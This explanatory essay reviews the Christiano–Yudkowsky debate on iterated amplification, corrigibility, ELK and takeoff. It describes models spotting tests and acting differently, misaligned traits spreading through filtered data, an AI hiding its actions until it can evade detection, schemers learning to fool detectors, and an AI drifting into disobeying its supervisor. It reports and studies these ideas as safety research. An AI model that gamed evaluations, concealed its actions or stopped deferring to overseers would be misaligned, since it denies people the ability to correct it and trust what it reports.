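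Another comment described an agent that devotes 99 per cent of its thinking to doing its job well and 1 per cent to working out whether it is being tested. In response, Christiano proposed giving the tester advantages that the outside world lacks. The tester might set the agent's internal activity directly instead of searching for a realistic situation that produces it. It might also look for something easier to find, such as any input that makes the agent *think* something suspicious.

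Advantages like these now look necessary. Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could already tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues tested what a student model picks up from its teacher besides the intended lesson, a question on which neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had experiments in 2018. They instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training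 and more than 60 per cent of the time after it.

Harmful traits were passed on in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with below 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

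The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. If a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small enough training step on anything the teacher produces, whatever the subject, will move the student towards the teacher.

These results are a concern for iterated amplification because developers would probably build each assistant from the same base model as the last. A flaw in A[n] could pass to A[n+1] through training data that looks harmless to any reader. Good traits could pass on too, which is somewhat reassuring for later rounds. But H is human and shares no base model with the first assistant, so H's good character can't reach it this way. The results also support Christiano's view that an overseer needs access to the model itself, since reading the data wouldn't have revealed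 the problem.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's later work focused on that access. In December 2021, when he was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (Filan, 2021), he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, on how to get a model to tell us what it knows when we can't check the answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know this, while a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. Developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions using the AI's internal knowledge, and reward it whenever people judge its answers to be right. But a reporter that says what the AI knows gives the same answers as one that says what a person would believe after watching the video, as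 long as people can judge the case correctly. The answers differ only when the camera has fooled people. Training a reporter to answer honestly therefore runs into the same X-and-only-X problem.

ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. It gave awards for useful ideas, but nobody solved the problem. Later that year, Christiano proposed a different approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would explain why a model normally does well in training, then flag any case where it seems to do well for another reason, such as a picture placed in front of the camera.

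In a recent account of ARC's research, a staff member speaking only for himself says this idea has mostly been set aside for now. He says nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work.

ARC now works mainly on analysing a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, without needing to observe one in a sample. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. If this worked, nobody would need to run Yudkowsky's 14 million checks to find the rare failure. So far, ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple neural networks with random parameters more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks have structure that the method must also account for. ARC suspects that it may have to track this structure as it forms during training, because a finished model could in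 principle be too scrambled to analyse. The same researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to do this.

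## Whether corrigibility can be passed on in small steps

Christiano hopes to pass on corrigibility because he doesn't expect each assistant to inherit its overseer's wishes perfectly. Zhu imagines a chain of well-meaning assistants, each delegating to the next, in which the one 100 layers down has a badly distorted idea of what the first person wanted. A corrigible assistant welcomes correction, so it can ask when it is unsure. Yudkowsky disputes both of the argument's premises, that corrigible AIs tend to stay corrigible and that each new assistant is only a little more capable than the ones that check it.

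### The basin of attraction

Christiano thinks corrigibility has a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that is only roughly corrigible at first will become more corrigible, much as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. In his view, the AI only has to realise that its operators want to know about its faults and fix them, and it has to want to help.

Christiano gave the example of an AI that tries to change his values through a pleasant conversation. If he asked what it was trying to achieve, it could tell him, and he could explain that he didn't want this. It could also lie, but further questions would probably expose inconsistencies unless it kept up an elaborate set of lies. Small faults would therefore come to light, and an AI could leave the basin only through a large, distinct failure. An AI that behaves well while it waits for a chance to seize power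 is already outside the basin, and Christiano relies on worst-case training to rule it out.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of training adds one unit of error. If the assistants correct half of the error they inherit, the total never exceeds two units. If the inherited error instead grows by 10 per cent a round, because flawed assistants are worse at checking, the total after 50 rounds is about 1,164 units.

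Zhu offers another reason for optimism. An AI that is extremely cautious about whether it is really helping will want to learn more ways things can go wrong, and what it learns will make it more cautious. Christiano admitted that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely. He would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if it turned out to be unlearnable or fragile.

One commenter asked what happens if the AI is honest but slightly biased in how it weighs moral arguments. Such an AI might offer to explain the case for some new value to Christiano, answer all his questions truthfully and still persuade him of something wrong. Nothing would then correct the AI, because it would still be deferring to Christiano, whose views had changed. Christiano agreed that an AI can only be corrigible to its current user, so it can move the basin by changing that user's views. He considered this a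 separate and less urgent problem. Even a perfect basin would therefore only keep people in control of the AI, without protecting their judgement.

### A mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky agrees that corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human values as a whole. He doubts that training on human judgements would find that core, because he thinks deference is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with how capable reasoning tends to work.

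Yudkowsky compared a deferential superintelligence to one that believes 51 is a prime number. Because 51 is 3 times 17, a mind that is good at arithmetic will keep finding evidence against the belief. To preserve it, the mind would have to act on the belief even to its own disadvantage, never accept that it was false and never repair the fault, while improving in every other way. Yudkowsky thought such a mind was possible and that its design was even fairly simple, but he didn't think developers would get there by training an AI on examples of what people would do if 51 were prime.

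Yudkowsky thought that almost any detailed way of thinking leads away from deference. He imagined a person brought up to obey aliens who eat babies. Someone of ordinary intelligence might go on obeying them, but someone far more intelligent, who understood the aliens exactly and could rewrite their own mind, would see that their own values didn't imply obedience.

The example of 51 is weaker than it looks, because the belief is false. As a later commenter pointed out, better reasoning corrects a factual mistake, but a wish to help people and leave them in charge of their own affairs isn't one. The alien example avoids this problem, since the person in it knows all the facts. However, that person's other values already conflict with obedience, and Christiano hopes to train an AI without such values.

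Christiano replied that there were three questions about corrigibility. The first is whether an AI trained to be corrigible in one situation will still be corrigible in a new one. Yudkowsky seemed to him to mostly have this question in mind, but Christiano's scheme doesn't rely on the answer, because developers keep training the AI on the situations it meets. Christiano was interested in the other two. The second is how much larger a model must be to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job, and the third is whether agents can combine into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimisation. He could see why someone might think the third question contained the whole problem, and said he would be very happy if their disagreement turned out to lie there.

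He first wrote that he didn't care whether corrigibility carries over to new situations, but later called that "much too strong". He said it matters for many other approaches, but not for this one. His answer makes the scheme depend less on an AI's own loyalty than the image of the bowl suggests, and more on an overseer that can recognise incorrigible behaviour in each new situation before it does lasting harm.

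### Drift

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later questioned whether corrigibility is stable. Developers who train an AI to reduce a measured error can be fairly sure that the error will fall, but they have no such measure of corrigibility because it depends on the AI's motives. The AI must therefore notice and correct its own drift while its beliefs and goals are changing, and some of those changes could damage its ability to notice the drift.

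Byrnes illustrated this with an AI that adopts its supervisor's attitudes because it wants to help her. It reads more psychology, realises how much she loves her best friend and comes to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what would happen if she ever tried to hurt the friend, and decides that it wouldn't obey her in that one case. It has stopped being corrigible, although it never lied and never set out to change its goals.

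Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who also took part in the 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, answered that any goal can drift in this way. An AI trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy it, and end up working for free. He also argued that corrigibility need not be fragile just because an AI can change in so many ways. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but people keep glasses intact at home by handling them with care.

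Byrnes agreed that the problem is general, but said that the basin of attraction was supposed to solve it. His reply seems right. An agent that wants to keep its goals will choose its actions carefully, but it can't know how a new idea will affect those goals until it has had the idea. By then it may no longer want to change back. But Shah's point shows that the problem is no worse for corrigibility than for other goals, which counts against Yudkowsky's stronger claim that deference is especially unnatural.

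### What recent training has shown

Developers of today's assistants rely on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that it sometimes does. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test based on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about well-behaved AIs. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

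Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

These findings suggest that the kind of training matters a great deal, and that an AI can look corrigible in the situations its developers test without being corrigible elsewhere. Such an AI wouldn't reliably help developers correct its faults, so the basin would be narrower than Christiano hopes. But the findings don't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky, which is about whether corrigibility survives large gains in intelligence.

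### Crossing a gap in small steps

Yudkowsky also doubted that dividing a large gain in intelligence into small ones would help. He didn't expect a chain of deferential agents at IQ 101, IQ 102 and so on to lead from a weak aligned AI to a very strong one if nobody knew how to get there directly. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 in a thousand years. On his view, the first AI able to build aligned successors would therefore have to be very smart and already dangerous, and to come from ordinary training.

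He compared the scheme to a political system in which voters elect people slightly smarter than themselves, who elect people slightly smarter again, up to the top of the government. He saw no reason why this would produce honest rulers, since adding layers doesn't teach people how to hold politicians to account if they don't already know how.

Christiano accepted part of Yudkowsky's argument. He thought any safe way to amplify an AI could probably also produce a safe AI without amplification, given enormous resources, and called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. His best guess was that this issue accounted for half of their disagreement. The rest was about whether anything like today's training could guarantee good behaviour in the worst case.

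Christiano compared his aim to writing a cryptography library. The first versions need a lot of repair, but once the library works, users can keep up with faster computers by choosing longer keys. He put the chance that alignment works this way at more than one in three, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90 per cent confident that it doesn't. So Christiano also thought it quite possible that each increase in ability would need new, improvised work.

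### Why the argument moved to takeoff speed

Passing on corrigibility in small steps also depends on how gradually AI improves. If progress is gradual, developers can use a slightly weaker AI that they trust to examine a stronger one. If AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks, the best available overseer may be far too weak. Developers can choose to train a modest successor, but they can't make their rivals do the same, and they may not know in advance how capable a new model will be.

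This helps explain why "takeoff", the passage from roughly human to vastly superhuman AI, took up so much of the conversations that Yudkowsky, Christiano, Shah, Soares and Richard Ngo held in late 2021. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff at length and hardly touched on amplification. The discussion post *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022) marked the end of the series.

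Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He thought that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. At some point, AI would make AI research twice as fast. The next doubling in speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff could therefore leave overseers very little time for each step near the end.

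Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. He agreed that a slightly worse AI always comes before a better one, but not that its effects must be only slightly smaller. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery of humans, yet they have far less than 10 per cent of the impact. He also gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks to about one part in 22,000 if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but grows about 22,000-fold if the factor is 1.001.

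His example of concealment is the most damaging to amplification. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of its actions from its operators would wait until it could hide everything, to avoid getting caught. The operators would then never see the minor betrayals that might have taught them to recognise a major one.

Christiano answered that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers try to make every AI as useful as they can, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought the human case still showed that a small change in design can greatly widen what a mind can do. Christiano did think a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI to speed up research, or were unable to, and then changed their minds.

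### The Olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction that would separate their views before it was too late to matter. They settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI had to be built before the contest and keep to its time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent.

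In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model outside the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

Yudkowsky won the bet, though he too had thought the result unlikely. The terms gave him one "bit" of credit because he had assigned the outcome twice the probability Christiano had. A reader who had trusted them equally might now trust Yudkowsky up to twice as much on such questions, though Christiano noted that neither of them had thought very carefully about this one. Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. He had also said that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because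 few people had invested in theorem proving.

This particular contest was also a poor test. Both systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved by then. The same systems might have missed gold in a slightly different year without anything about alignment having changed.

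### Whether AI can do the alignment research

The debate moved back toward amplification in 2022, when Christiano answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicted that AI would suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose improvements well before it could double the pace of AI research. He expected that by the time it could do that, it could also greatly speed up alignment research, so safety research would advance too during a rapid improvement in AI. He admitted that this doesn't solve the problem, since AIs might fail where people had failed.

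Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano thought this was probably wrong, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

Christiano also proposed animal breeding as a better analogy for training than natural selection. If people bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, he expected the descendants to stay friendly at least across the current range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the programme at every stage, it might not break down until far beyond that range. This is another form of iterated amplification. The breeders would have to be able to tell who is friendly, which becomes harder if the candidates understand the selection and want to pass it.

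By 2025, plans to hand alignment research to AI had become common. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Clymer proposed that human researchers focus on safely replacing themselves with AIs and leave aligning superintelligence to those AIs. He estimated that AIs working ten times faster than people would do about five years of human research in six months.

Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give good ones. He imagined that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would honestly say whether the foundation's forecast of human-level AI around 2050 rested on groundless conformity. The foundation could train the AI only on its own writing. Whenever the foundation held an essay contest about its mistakes, the judges gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than they had thought. Training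 on those verdicts would produce an AI that reassures the judges. Commenters objected that 2050 was only the middle of a wide range of estimates, but this doesn't affect the question. Yudkowsky said MIRI would face the same difficulty.

Clymer's answer relied on small steps. In his chain of simulated Yudkowskys, each one works for longer than the last but on fairly similar tasks, so the main danger is a successor that only pretends to be aligned. Each simulation would check its successor on limited work and then trust it to build the next. Like Christiano, Clymer used the image of a ball in a bowl. He also suggested that a varied population of simulations could notice and repair one another's faults.

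Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140, until the first group is supposedly in charge of a government. He also thought that an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous. Clymer accepted that this might happen by default and said that most of the work left for humans was to prevent it in the earliest simulations.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked what developers would do when they caught an early simulation scheming. Training it to stop showing signs of scheming might just make it better at hiding them. Another commenter suggested using the detector only to choose between training methods, never as a training target. Developers who discard methods that produce detectable schemers put much less pressure on a model to fool the detector, though a scheme the detector always misses would still get through.

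Clymer eventually traced the disagreement to the last stage of training, on tasks whose results people can't easily check. He wanted an AI to learn how people improve their opinions rather than to repeat its developers' current ones, and he would examine whether it responded to new evidence as the most reasonable people do. This would answer Yudkowsky if people can recognise good reasoning more reliably than correct conclusions, as Christiano's remark about checking research suggests. The judges in Yudkowsky's example can't do this, because they would take any argument that left them more worried as a sign of bad reasoning.
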